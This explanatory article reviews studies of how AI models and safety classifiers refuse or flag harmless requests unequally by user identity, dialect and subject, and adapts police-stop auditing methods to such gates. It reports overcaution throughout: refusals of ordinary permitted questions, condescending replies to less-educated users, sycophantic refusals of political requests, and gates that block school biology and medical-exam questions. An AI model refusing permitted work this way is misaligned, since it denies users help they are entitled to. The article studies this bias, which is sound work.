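In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) sent more than 225,000 requests to GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Some were for "censored information", which OpenAI's terms restricted. GPT-3.5 refused these more often for younger personas than for older ones, for women than for men, and for Asian Americans than for other ethnic groups.

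Each group was represented by only five biographies, which ChatGPT wrote as a set. To see how much the choice of biographies mattered, Li and colleagues compared two sets for Black users with each other, and did the same for white users. Refusals of political requests didn't differ significantly between sets for the same identity, but refusals of requests for censored information did. Those refusals are the most relevant to malicious intent, and the group differences in them could therefore come from incidental details in the biographies. For example, every Asian-American biography named the country the family had come from, but not all the Black and white ones did. The youngest personas were also 13 to 17 years old, and it may be reasonable for a model to refuse a child something it would tell an adult.

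The political requests show that refusal rates can differ by identity without any suspicion of the user. When asked to argue for conservative positions, GPT-3.5 refused liberal personas 76% of the time and conservative personas 44%. When asked to argue for liberal positions, it refused conservative personas 68% of the time and liberal personas 40%. Li and colleagues call this sycophancy, a tendency to give users what they seem likely to agree with. Stating a political ideology did not significantly change how often the model refused requests for censored information.

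*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) used multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. Almost nobody could do harm with the answers. The table shows how often three models declined to choose an answer.

| Model | No biography | Less-educated, non-native speaker of English |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.61% | Almost 11% |
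| GPT-4 | 0.19% | 0.03% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.95% | 1.83% |

Only Claude refused these users more often. Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language about 44% of the time for less-educated users and less than 1% of the time for highly educated ones. In one reply, Claude wrote that the terminology seemed to be outside the user's experience "in your small village". Underestimating a user's ability, as Claude did here, is different from suspecting a bad motive, but the user gets no answer in either case.

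Suspicion may explain some of the other refusals. Claude withheld answers about nuclear power, weapons and drugs from less-educated users from Iran or Russia, but answered the same questions for other people. It also withheld answers about anatomy, women's health and Judaism, though those refusals are more consistent with a stereotype about what such users ought to read than with a fear of what they might do. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their model-written biographies were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effects.

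### Repeats on newer models

The most similar test on recent models varied what users said about their health instead of their education. In *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, Yildirim (2026) gave AI agents the harmless versions of 176 tasks from AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out malicious work. In one condition, the user added a biography saying they were a project coordinator who likes reading and films. In another, the same biography ended with "I have a mental health condition."

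| Harmless tasks refused | No biography | Ordinary biography | Biography with mental health sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |

The ordinary biography accounts for more than half of the 18-point increase for Opus 4.5. The mental health sentence added about eight points, or 14 of the 176 tasks. If Yildirim had compared only the first and last conditions, the whole increase would have looked like a reaction to mental illness. Yildirim describes such effects as modest and not always statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

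A model might refuse because it associates mental illness with danger, because it wants to protect a vulnerable person, or because the sentence contains a sensitive keyword. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. In a smaller test, mentioning a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect, so the effect may be specific to mental health.

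Haq and Saldías's experiment is a cleaner comparison for race because it changes only one word, from "white" to "Black", but it used a small open model. Neither experiment repeats the education and nationality test on which Claude 3 Opus did so badly.

### When users say they have permission

A claim of authorisation bears directly on intent, yet it can make refusal more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 21.8% of prompts that included a claim such as "I'm on the blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of the rest. The study counted vague, generic advice as refusal too.

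Students may have been more likely to mention their role when they expected a refusal, which would explain some of the gap. Campbell and colleagues therefore removed the claims and tried again, and the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. But they seem to have reworded only the refused prompts, in which case the rate could not have risen, and a few prompts might have succeeded on a second attempt even with the claims left in. Prompts that combined a claim of authorisation with words such as "exploit" or "payload" were refused 50% of the time, but the other percentages imply that there were only about ten such prompts.

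A model can have reason to distrust users who say they are authorised. Suppose 6% of honest defenders say this, while 30% of attackers do because they expect it to help. The claim would then multiply the odds of malice by five, and an honest user who made it would look more suspicious than one who didn't. Because attackers can adapt to whatever a model rewards, an unverified claim will never be strong evidence of innocence. But Mythos 5.1 readily accepts such claims, which suggests that not all newer models treat them as evidence of guilt. Programmes that verify a user's role outside the conversation, such as OpenAI's Daybreak Blue, avoid the problem for users who can get in.

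### Harmless requests that name a group

A request can also mention a group without revealing whether the user belongs to it. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, partly with ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about 13 social groups, about half of them hateful and half harmless. Llama 3.1 8B refused to engage with 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, 16.3% of those about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people. An earlier model, Llama 3 8B, refused to respond to a message whose writer was "proud to be Jewish" because its reply might seem discriminatory.

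These inputs are statements, so they don't specify what the user wants the model to do. A model that treats them as text to continue or endorse may refuse more often than it would if the user asked a clear question. Refusal rates also vary greatly between models. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 3.3% of the harmless statements and DeepSeek R1 7B refused 0.9%. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that such behaviour is stable within model families, but they report rates from 2.0% to 17.1% for Llama models, so the result for Llama 3.1 8B is a poor guide even to other Llama models.

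Across the 21 models, there was almost no correlation between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On a separate set of borderline requests, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% of harmless requests and complied with 0.2% of harmful ones. DeepSeek R1 7B also rarely refused harmless requests, but it complied with 29.7% of harmful ones.

When a model refuses harmful requests about some groups more often than about others, it protects those groups unequally. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, wrote 800 templates for hateful requests and inserted the names of 41 groups. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims, and least often when it was Taoists. They also refused more often for Mexicans than for Americans, Canadians or the French. Gemini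 and Llama refused more often for transgender people than for men or women, while GPT-4o showed no significant difference by gender.

Jewish people are near the top of both lists, which suggests a common cause. If a group's name appears often in the hateful examples used for safety training, a model may learn to treat the name itself as a warning sign. It would then more often refuse both hate against that group and harmless conversation about it. Al Hasan and Biswas consider gaps in training data the most likely explanation for the uneven protection they found, though they did not examine that data.

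They also report that models protect disabled people less well, but their figures support this much less clearly. Airavata, a small Indian model, complied with 9.0% of hateful prompts about people with mental disabilities, its worst result for any group. Most of the other models did no worse on these prompts than on those about several other groups.

Other experiments have a model adopt or predict a group's point of view. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open models how, for example, a Black person would rate the offensiveness of a text. On the two sensitive tasks they tested, the models refused 14.7% of the time for a Black person and 12.3% for a white person, compared with 4.3% for a man. The white persona had the second-highest refusal rate of all 15, so the effect was not limited to minorities. It was also uneven across races, since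 the Asian persona was not among the five that the models refused most.

The choice of model mattered more than the persona. On the offensiveness task, the refusal rate was 87% for Llama 2 13B but only 0.1% for the later Llama 3.2 3B. Gemma's rate rose instead, from under 0.2% in the first generation to 13.2% in one second-generation model. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues suspect that earlier research overestimated the effect of personas, because a study using another model or task could have reached a very different conclusion.

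*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) tested models by having them play respondents to a survey about abortion stigma. Llama 3.1 8B failed at least once in three attempts for 8.1% of white personas and 75.0% of personas whose race was listed as "Other". No other model in the study refused for any persona. Some of Llama's refusals mentioned that a minor was involved, so age also contributed to the pattern.

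Commercial systems still show disparities of this kind. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models to alter photographs of people to match various identities, and GPT's refusal rates differed between identities that included "gay" and those that included "straight". Refusing to make a face look gay may be reasonable because the request invites a stereotype, but a request to make a face look straight invites one too. GPT also sometimes gave different verdicts on the same photograph and prompt, so a single refusal is weak evidence of a disparity.

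### Which subjects Fable 5 blocked

Subject matter had a much larger effect than identity on the gates around Fable 5 at launch. In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* took 120 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam questions, and asked Fable 5 to reply with only the letter of the right answer. The gate blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

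| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 |

One of the blocked questions asked how natural selection would affect the height of giraffes. In the probe, the higher block rate for school biology than for virology was taken as a sign that the gate could not tell coursework from research. That may be true, but with 15 questions per subject, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the underlying rates were the same. The questions were also the first 15 in each subject, not a random sample.

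The zero for computer security is uncertain for the same reason. A gate that blocked 18% of such questions would still let all 15 through about one time in 20. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the testing company Vals AI's questions on biology and cybersecurity. The two tests probably used different kinds of security question. MMLU's questions are about concepts, and the cybersecurity gate may have reacted mainly to requests to perform a task, such as finding a flaw in a program.

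A larger test that July found that the blocks were uneven within medicine. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, reported that Fable 5 refused 17.4% of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam, while Opus 4.8 refused 0.4%. Their breakdown implies that Fable 5 refused about 30% of questions from Step 1, which covers basic science, and about 3% of those from the later, more clinical steps. A medical student revising basic science would therefore have been refused about ten times as often as one revising how to treat patients.

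Refusals were most common for rare diseases. Okonkwo and colleagues gave Fable 5 lists of symptoms from 1,122 rare-disease cases and asked for likely diagnoses, in a prompt that described the user as a specialist physician. Fable 5 refused 99.4% of the cases. They then resubmitted the refused cases in plainer wording that didn't mention a physician, and Fable 5 answered 9.3% of them. Because they didn't also resubmit the original wording, some of that improvement may be random.

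The remaining blocks varied with the type of disease. In a collection made up largely of severe inborn metabolic disorders, such as phenylketonuria, 99.7% of the cases were still blocked. In another collection, 48.8% were, and most of the cases that Fable 5 answered were autoimmune diseases of adults, such as lupus. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these percentages to the original prompt, but the numbers are consistent only with the plainer one. They also found that references to early death did not explain the refusals.

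### What Anthropic's changes did

Anthropic has since replaced the gates that these results describe. It intended most of the biology blocks as part of its safety margin. Anthropic says the 85% cut in biology fallbacks in August should mostly help students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model.

Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports a further change in September, when users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session by the cybersecurity gate. Part of that decrease came from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.1 were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

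An overall reduction in fallbacks can leave the worst-affected users no better off. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch came from students, patients and clinicians, and 100 from professional researchers. If an update eliminated 850 of the 900 but none of the researchers' 100, total fallbacks would drop by 85%, but the researchers' share of those remaining would rise from 10% to 67%. Anthropic has not published fallback rates by occupation, but the rules it describes would tend to increase researchers' share.

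### How a subject rule burdens a profession

A rule about subjects can fall heavily on one group even if the gate has no information about who belongs to it. Let f₁ be the share of harmless requests on a sensitive subject that the gate flags, and f₀ the share it flags on everything else. If a fraction m of a group's harmless requests concern the sensitive subject, the group's false positive rate is

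m × f₁ + (1 − m) × f₀

and the difference between groups A and B is

(m_A − m_B) × (f₁ − f₀)

Suppose a gate flags 90% of harmless virology requests and 0.1% of other harmless requests. A virologist who spends half her requests on virology has a false positive rate of about 45%. An office worker who asks about a virus once in 1,000 requests has a rate of about 0.2%. If the two sent the same question, the gate would treat them identically, so a paired-prompt test that changed only the user's stated job would find no disparity.

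The formula assumes that everyone asks about the subject in the same way, which is often untrue. Professionals use technical terms that also appear in dangerous requests. In Campbell and colleagues' data, models refused 30.5% of prompts with words such as "exploit" or "shell" and 11.2% of prompts without them. They refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system harder to attack, 34.3% of requests to analyse malware, and none of the requests about reading logs. These prompts were not matched pairs, so the harder tasks may account for some of the difference.

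The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained one program to predict refusals from attack terms and claims of authorisation, and another from a numerical summary of each prompt's meaning. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the first scored 0.57 and the second 0.83. Banning fewer words would therefore not have solved the problem, because a defender's request resembles an attacker's in meaning as well as vocabulary.

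*BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which covers biology, puts more emphasis on wording. It reports that AI agents refused a significant amount of routine research, and warns that a safeguard may refuse a task because of its keywords yet miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file. If so, a biologist who names the organism she works on would face more suspicion than an attacker who leaves it out.

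There is a good argument for accepting some of this burden. Virologists ask about viruses more than anyone else, so any effective limit on dangerous virology will affect them most, and the harm it prevents could be enormous. The argument is weaker for the giraffe question, whose answer would not help an attacker. It is also weaker when a provider could verify professionals and lift the restriction for them.

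### When a subject stands in for a group

The same formula applies to religion. Suppose Jewish users mention Jewish people in 10% of their harmless messages and other users in 1%. If a gate wrongly flags 16% of the harmless messages that mention Jewish people, close to the rate for Llama 3.1 8B, and 1% of all other harmless messages, the false positive rate is 2.5% for Jewish users and 1.15% for everyone else. Meta's former rule on "shaheed" worked similarly, since Arabic speakers use the word far more than other people do.

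Claude 3 Opus withheld answers about nuclear power from some Iranian users but answered other people's questions on the subject, so nationality itself changed the outcome. A rule based on subject would have blocked everyone who asked, and would have affected Iranians more than others only if they asked more often.

Health is a likely case because people ask most about the conditions they live with. The gate that Okonkwo and colleagues tested would probably have blocked the parent of a child with phenylketonuria more often than an adult with lupus, though they tested it on lists of symptoms, not parents' questions. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) found that four Chinese models refused prompts about disease, disability, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation more often than prompts about age or education. Some of those refusals were appropriate because many of the prompts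 invited negative remarks about a group, but a person who wants to discuss her own disability has to use the same words.

Exemptions can create their own disparities. At launch, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1, its model for vetted users, only to a set of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to include international partners. Fable 5.1 blocked a virologist in Lyon and one in Boston under the same rule, but at first only the Boston virologist could hope for an exemption.

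## Benchmark tests, which compare flag rates with an expected rate

The simplest benchmark test of a gate is a ratio:

disparity ratio = group's share of flags / group's share of the comparison population

A ratio of 1 means that the group's flags are in proportion to its numbers, and a ratio of 2 means that it gets twice as many flags as that. Most of the disagreement is about which denominator to use.

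Suppose a gate made 1,000 flags last month, all on questions about computer security, and 300 were on questions from people who write in Indian English, many of whom work in software. The figures here are invented.

| Comparison population | Total | Indian English writers | Their share | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10% | 3.0 |
| All requests | 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 20% | 1.5 |
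| Requests about security | 50,000 | 20,000 | 40% | 0.75 |

The same 300 flags are three times the expected number by one measure and a quarter below it by another. Counting users shows how the burden of flags falls on people, which matters if someone can lose an account after repeated flags. Counting requests adjusts for heavier use. Comparing by subject comes closest to showing whether the gate treats similar requests alike.

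But if the auditor uses the gate's own topic filter to decide which requests are about security, the filter's mistakes end up in the denominator. Suppose the filter misclassified 10,000 harmless messages in Indian English as security requests, and the gate's second stage then cleared them all. Without those messages, the group sent 10,000 of 40,000 security requests, or 25%, and the ratio rises from 0.75 to 1.2.

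The results for real traffic stops also depend on the expected rate chosen. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) compared more than 60 million stops by American state patrols with the driving-age population. In most places, officers stopped Hispanic drivers about as often as white drivers. After adjustment for age and other factors, the Hispanic stop rate was 0.7 times the white rate, because Hispanic drivers were younger on average and officers stop young drivers more. The adjusted comparison still didn't account for how much or how well people drove.

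### Past arrests as the expected rate

In 1999, New York's police commissioner, Howard Safir, argued that the people his officers stopped resembled the violent criminals whom victims described, which would make the city's population the wrong comparison. *An Analysis of the New York City Police Department's "Stop-and-Frisk" Policy* (Gelman, Fagan and Kiss, 2007) tested this argument on 125,000 pedestrian stops from 1998 and early 1999. Black people made up 51% of the stops and 26% of the population, while Hispanic people made up 33% of the stops and 24% of the population. Nobody knows how many crimes each group commits, so the study used each group's arrests in the previous year as a proxy.

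For every arrest of a white person in 1997, police later made 1.24 stops of white people, compared with 1.54 stops per arrest for Black people and 1.72 for Hispanic people. The gap was smaller than in the population comparison, but it could still have arisen because police stop more people of every group in high-crime areas. Gelman and colleagues therefore adjusted for differences between the city's 75 precincts and analysed each type of crime separately. Relative to arrests, police stopped Black people 2.5 times as often as white people on suspicion of violent crime, and Hispanic people 1.9 times as often. For weapons offences, the ratios were 1.8 and 1.6.

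Relative to arrests, police stopped Black people slightly less often than white people for property crimes. Gelman and colleagues write that the same was true of drug crimes, but their estimates show that police stopped Black people at least as often for those. They did not conclude that the police had discriminated, since records of stops can't show why officers made them. Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented in stops with low hit rates, which Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016) later attributed in *Precinct or Prejudice* partly to where police concentrated their stops and partly to discriminatory enforcement.

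The weakness of this method is that arrests are police decisions too. If officers arrest Black people for conduct they overlook in white people, the arrest figures exaggerate Black offending and raise the expected number of stops, which hides bias in the stops themselves.

For a gate, past flags, past bans or annotators' labels could do the same. *Mitigating Racial Biases in Toxic Language Detection with an Equity-Based Ensemble Framework* (2021) describes a collection of tweets in which annotators had labelled 84% of those in African American English (AAE) toxic, compared with 26% of those in standard English. An auditor who used these labels to set the expected rates would approve a classifier that flagged AAE tweets 3.2 times as often as standard English ones. But some such labels are probably mistakes, as Sap and colleagues' experiment with annotators suggested.

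Making no adjustment can create the opposite problem. *How AI Fails* (2025) compares a toxicity model's scores on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in standard English. The two sets aren't matched for content, so a difference in average scores could come from the tweets' topics as well as their dialect.

### The veil of darkness

In *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops*, Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared stops in daylight with stops after dark, so they didn't need an outside comparison population. Officers can see a driver's race less easily after dark. If race affects whom they stop, Black drivers should make up a larger share of stops in daylight.

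The people on the road at midnight differ from those at noon, so the test compares stops at the same time of day in different seasons. At 6:30 p.m. in Oakland, California, it is light in summer and dark in winter, but much the same people should be driving home from work. The test statistic is

K = odds that a stopped driver is Black in daylight / the same odds in darkness

where the odds are the number of stopped Black drivers divided by the number of other stopped drivers. A value above 1 suggests profiling.

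An earlier analysis had found that Black people made up 56% of the drivers stopped in Oakland but 35% of its residents, a disparity ratio of 1.6. The veil-of-darkness test gave the opposite result. Between 5:19 and 9:06 p.m., when it is light for part of the year and dark for the rest, Black drivers made up 52% of stops in daylight and 57% in darkness, which gives a daylight-to-darkness odds ratio (K) of about 0.8.

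Grogger and Ridgeway concluded that there was little evidence of profiling. RAND's summary of the research, *Assessing Racial Profiling More Credibly*, uses a stronger heading, "No Evidence of Racial Profiling in Stop Decisions". But the comparison used only 1,130 stops, so the five-point difference has a margin of error of about six points. Officers also failed to report as many as 70% of stops early in the study. The missing reports don't bias the comparison if officers reported the same share of each race's stops in daylight as in darkness, but they could hide profiling if officers left out the daylight stops in which they had profiled someone.

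A team led from Stanford University later ran the test on nearly 100 million stops by 21 state patrols and 35 city police departments. Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after dark, as would be expected if police were profiling. In Texas, according to NYU, the share fell from about 25% just before sunset to about 20% just after dusk. The team also ran a stricter version using only the weeks around the spring and autumn clock changes, so that the season hardly varied. In that version, darkness lowered the odds that a stopped driver was Black by about 3% for state patrols and 4% for city police. Both drops are very unlikely to be due to chance.

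These percentages do not measure how much profiling there was. Grogger and Ridgeway prove that K understates the effect of race when darkness only partly hides a driver's race. Street lights help officers see drivers, and an officer may also guess the driver's race from the car.

The test can also fail if drivers behave differently after dark. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross (2017) examine whether a result like Oakland's indicates discrimination in favour of Black drivers, given that the city's police had been heavily criticised for discriminating against them. Black drivers who expect profiling might drive more carefully in daylight, when officers can see them. Officers would then have fewer reasons to stop them, and K could fall below 1 despite profiling. Broken tail lights could also lower K, because officers notice them mainly at night and they may be more common on Black drivers' cars.

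### Rewriting messages to hide their style

For a gate, the equivalent of darkness would be a uniform writing style. An auditor could have a model rewrite a sample of real requests in plain standard English, then run the gate on both versions. If style affects the gate, groups with a distinctive style should receive a larger share of the flags on the originals than on the rewrites.

Suppose AAE speakers wrote 20% of a sample of harmless requests. The gate flags 1,000 of the original requests, 400 of them in AAE. After rewriting, it flags 250 of the requests that had been in AAE and still flags 600 of the others. K is (400/600) / (250/600), or 1.6, so style affects which requests are flagged. But AAE speakers still receive 29% of the flags after rewriting, which is more than their 20% share of the requests. Grammar and spelling cannot explain that excess, though the subjects people ask about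 might.

The rewriting test sends the same messages through the gate twice, so neither the users nor their topics can change. The test for traffic stops lacks this advantage. It requires the risk within each racial group to be the same in daylight and darkness, as Yuan and Ye (2026) stress in *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*. When they fitted separate models to daytime and night-time stops in New York, the estimated risks differed greatly.

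Rewriting a message can change its meaning. If the model turned "How I'm supposed to get in?" into "How do I reset the password?", it would remove an ambiguity along with the dialect, and the test would attribute the effects of both changes to dialect. The model might also tone down a real threat. Other clues to a user's background, such as a mention of a neighbourhood or a church, would remain after the rewriting, just as a distinctive car can still be recognised in the dark.

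Rewording a message may also change the verdict, whatever the dialect. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) builds sets of paraphrases from 2,000 prompts to find cases where a model accepts one harmless phrasing and refuses a near-equivalent. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) measures how much guard models' scores vary between paraphrases. An auditor therefore needs to rewrite the standard English messages too. In the invented example, flags on those messages stayed at 600, which makes it more likely that the drop for AAE messages came from dialect.

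The rewriting model may also refuse some messages. GPT-5.4 refused to translate some of Kim and colleagues' harmful prompts, so they kept only those it had translated into all five dialects. An audit that dropped refused messages could lose the ones the gate was most likely to flag.

It is unclear whether any provider has run this test on a live gate, but researchers have done parts of it. Kim and colleagues had a second model turn their dialect prompts back into standard English, though they did this to check the translations. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) translated AAE tweets into the English typical of white users to correct the tweets' labels. This method changes a classifier's training data and does not test a finished gate.

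Another approach compares people with themselves. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) uses drivers whose race police recorded differently at different stops, and finds that officers were more likely to search or arrest the same driver when they perceived the driver as Hispanic. A provider could likewise compare how often it flags the same users when they write in AAE and when they write in standard English. It would have to compare messages on the same subject, since people often write more formally about work.

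### Controlling for too little or too much

Auditors often use regression, which estimates the difference between groups after adjusting for several other factors at once. Leaving out a legitimate factor causes omitted-variable bias. For example, if one group asks about computer security more often, a regression that doesn't adjust for the subject of the request will attribute the extra flags to the group.

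Included-variable bias comes from adjusting for a factor that is part of the unfairness. *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) illustrates it with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many Black workers and had little to do with the job. A regression that adjusted for diplomas would have hidden much of the disparity, because it would have compared only workers with the same education.

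Jung and colleagues then examined 2.2 million stops in New York from 2008 to 2011, to see whom officers frisked after stopping them.

| Adjustment | Odds of a frisk for Black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| None | About 1.7 |
| All recorded factors | About 1.2 |
| Estimated risk of carrying a weapon | About 2 |

The figure of 1.2 is misleadingly low because the recorded factors included "furtive movements", which were correlated with race but did little to predict whether someone had a weapon. For the last row, Jung and colleagues used all the recorded information to estimate each person's chance of carrying a weapon, then compared people with similar chances, so a factor counts only to the extent that it predicts weapons. The resulting disparity is larger than the unadjusted one because an estimated 2.7% of the white people police stopped were armed, compared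 with 1.5% of the Black people and 1.7% of the Hispanic people. The disparity persisted when Jung and colleagues allowed for an unrecorded factor that tripled the odds of both a frisk and a weapon.

For a gate, the equivalent of a furtive movement could be an informal phrase. Suppose the phrase appears in 20% of one group's harmless requests and 5% of another's, and the gate flags 10% of harmless requests with the phrase and 1% of those without it. The groups' false positive rates are then 2.8% and 1.45%. Adjusting for the phrase would remove the difference, but if the phrase has nothing to do with malice, it causes the disparity without justifying it. There is a better case for adjusting for a subject that carries real risk, such as virology.

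Adjusting for risk is harder when an AI system blocks a request than when police frisk someone, because blocking the request doesn't show whether the suspicion was right. The provider would have to estimate risk from reviewers' judgements, which can be biased in the same way as annotators' labels.

### Records that begin with a stop

Police records usually contain nothing about the people officers saw but did not stop. Suppose officers see 1,000 white people and 1,000 Black people, and 100 in each group are behaving dangerously. They stop all the dangerous people, plus 200 harmless Black people. They use force on half of the dangerous people and a tenth of the harmless people they stopped. The records will show force in 50% of stops of white people and only 23% of stops of Black people, even though officers used force on 70 Black people and 50 white people.

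Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argue that this problem affects many studies of police behaviour, and that adding more control variables often cannot fix it. If stops are assumed to be unbiased, New York data imply that officers handcuffed about 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias between 2003 and 2013. Correcting for biased stops raises that estimate to about 56,000. The same correction raises the estimated discriminatory share of force against Black and Hispanic people from 10% to 39%.

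The correction depends on an outside estimate that about a third of stops were themselves discriminatory. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) report in *Corrigendum* that a coding error in their earlier analysis had given Black civilians the figure meant for Hispanic civilians, 0.35 instead of 0.32. Fixing the error changed some results slightly but did not change the conclusions.

*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) instead uses surveys to estimate whom the police encounter. With one national survey, its adjusted risk ratio for police use of force in New York was about 29. The paper acknowledges that the surveys only approximate actual encounters, and a national survey may poorly reflect whom New York officers encounter. Using surveys to correct the records therefore brings back the problem of choosing a comparison population.

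Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, reply that biased stops or arrests need not prevent researchers from studying a later decision. Their example is a prosecutor who reads the file on an arrested person and decides whether to bring charges. Researchers can estimate whether race affects charging among the people arrested, provided they have all the relevant information that the prosecutor used. The estimate could be wrong if prosecutors also saw witness statements that the researchers did not have, and these were more common in white people's cases. Even a sound estimate would not show whether the arrests were unfair.

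This reply is easier to accept when different people make the two decisions than when one officer both stops someone and uses force. It suits two-stage gates because the second classifier classifies the text separately. An auditor could test that classifier on the requests that reach it, but would need all of its input, including earlier messages and files.

Testing only the second stage could still miss a disparity. If the topic filter wrongly passed on many harmless AAE messages and the second classifier cleared most of them, that classifier's flag rate for AAE would look low, even if AAE speakers received more false flags overall. A provider can avoid this problem more easily than a police department can, by keeping a random sample of all requests, including those the topic filter did not pass on.

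## Outcome and threshold tests, which compare how often flags are right

Outcome tests compare hit rates, so they do not need an expected flag rate. Gary Becker's *Nobel Lecture* (1993) explains the reasoning with mortgages. Researchers had compared how often banks approved minority and white applicants with similar incomes and credit histories, and Becker thought they should compare the profits on the loans instead. A bank that is prejudiced against Black applicants will lend to a white applicant who is barely worth the risk and turn down a Black applicant who is just as good. The Black applicants it approves will then be safer on average, so the bank will earn more on their loans.

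A search is a burden, so the expected difference is in the opposite direction. If police search Black drivers on weaker evidence than white drivers, their searches of Black drivers should turn up contraband less often. The same reasoning applies to a gate's flags.

Becker's argument is about borderline applicants, whose race decides whether they get the loan, but the test compares averages over everyone who got one. Much of the later dispute is about this difference between borderline and average borrowers.

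### The Maryland searches

Knowles, Persico and Todd (1999), in *Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches*, built a model of policing in which the gap disappears. Officers choose whom to search, and drivers choose whether to carry drugs. Let γ be the probability that police search a given type of driver, u the driver's gain from carrying drugs if they don't, and j the loss if they do. Carrying drugs pays only while

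(1 − γ)u − γj > 0

so the driver is indifferent when γ = u / (u + j). An officer, meanwhile, gains from searching any type of driver whose chance of carrying drugs exceeds t, the cost of a search relative to the value of a find. If one type exceeded t, officers would search it constantly and its members would stop carrying drugs. If it fell below t, officers would leave it alone and its members would start again. The two sides settle where every type has exactly the same chance, t, of carrying drugs.

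In this model, an officer is prejudiced if their t is lower for one race. Unprejudiced officers may still search one race more often. Suppose members of one group gain 1 from carrying drugs if they aren't searched and lose 9 if they are. Police then have to search them 10% of the time to keep carrying in check. If the loss is only 4, the rate is 20%. When officers are unprejudiced, the hit rate is t in both groups, so a researcher can test for prejudice by comparing hit rates, without knowing what else the officers saw.

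Knowles and colleagues used about 1,600 searches on Interstate 95 from January 1995 to January 1999, which Maryland's state police had to record under the settlement of a racial profiling lawsuit. Black drivers accounted for 63% of the searches, although a study for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had found that only 18% of the road's drivers were Black. Officers found drugs in 34% of searches of Black drivers, 32% of searches of white drivers and 11% of searches of Hispanic drivers. The difference between Black and white drivers could easily be due to chance. The Hispanic rate was significantly lower, though it was based on only 97 searches. The results were therefore consistent with no prejudice against Black drivers, but not with equal treatment of Hispanic drivers.

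Officers who used race because it helped them find drugs would show "no prejudice" under this test, even though innocent Black drivers would undergo more searches than innocent white drivers. The ACLU's lawyers had drawn the opposite conclusion from nearly equal hit rates (28.4% and 28.8%), arguing that police didn't need to search so many Black drivers to find drugs. A gate that used dialect as a weak but accurate predictor of malice could pass an outcome test in the same way.

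### Objections to the Maryland result

Interstate 95 accounted for only about a third of the searches that police recorded under the settlement. *Reconsidering Racial Bias in Motor Vehicle Searches* (Sanga, 2009) analysed all the recorded searches for the same years and found hit rates of 35% for white drivers, 29% for Black drivers and 10% for Hispanic drivers. With data up to 2006, the rates were 38%, 28% and 8%. On Interstate 95 alone, the difference between Black and white drivers remained insignificant. Sanga suggests that police may have responded to the lawsuit, which mainly concerned that road. If so, the original study examined the road where officers had most reason to be careful.

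The burden of a search may also vary from place to place. Adjusting for location reduced the gap between Black and white drivers from 9.8 to 7.7 percentage points in the searches that Sanga could locate. But if commanders had directed too many searches to minority neighbourhoods, this adjustment would hide part of the discrimination, which is the included-variable problem again.

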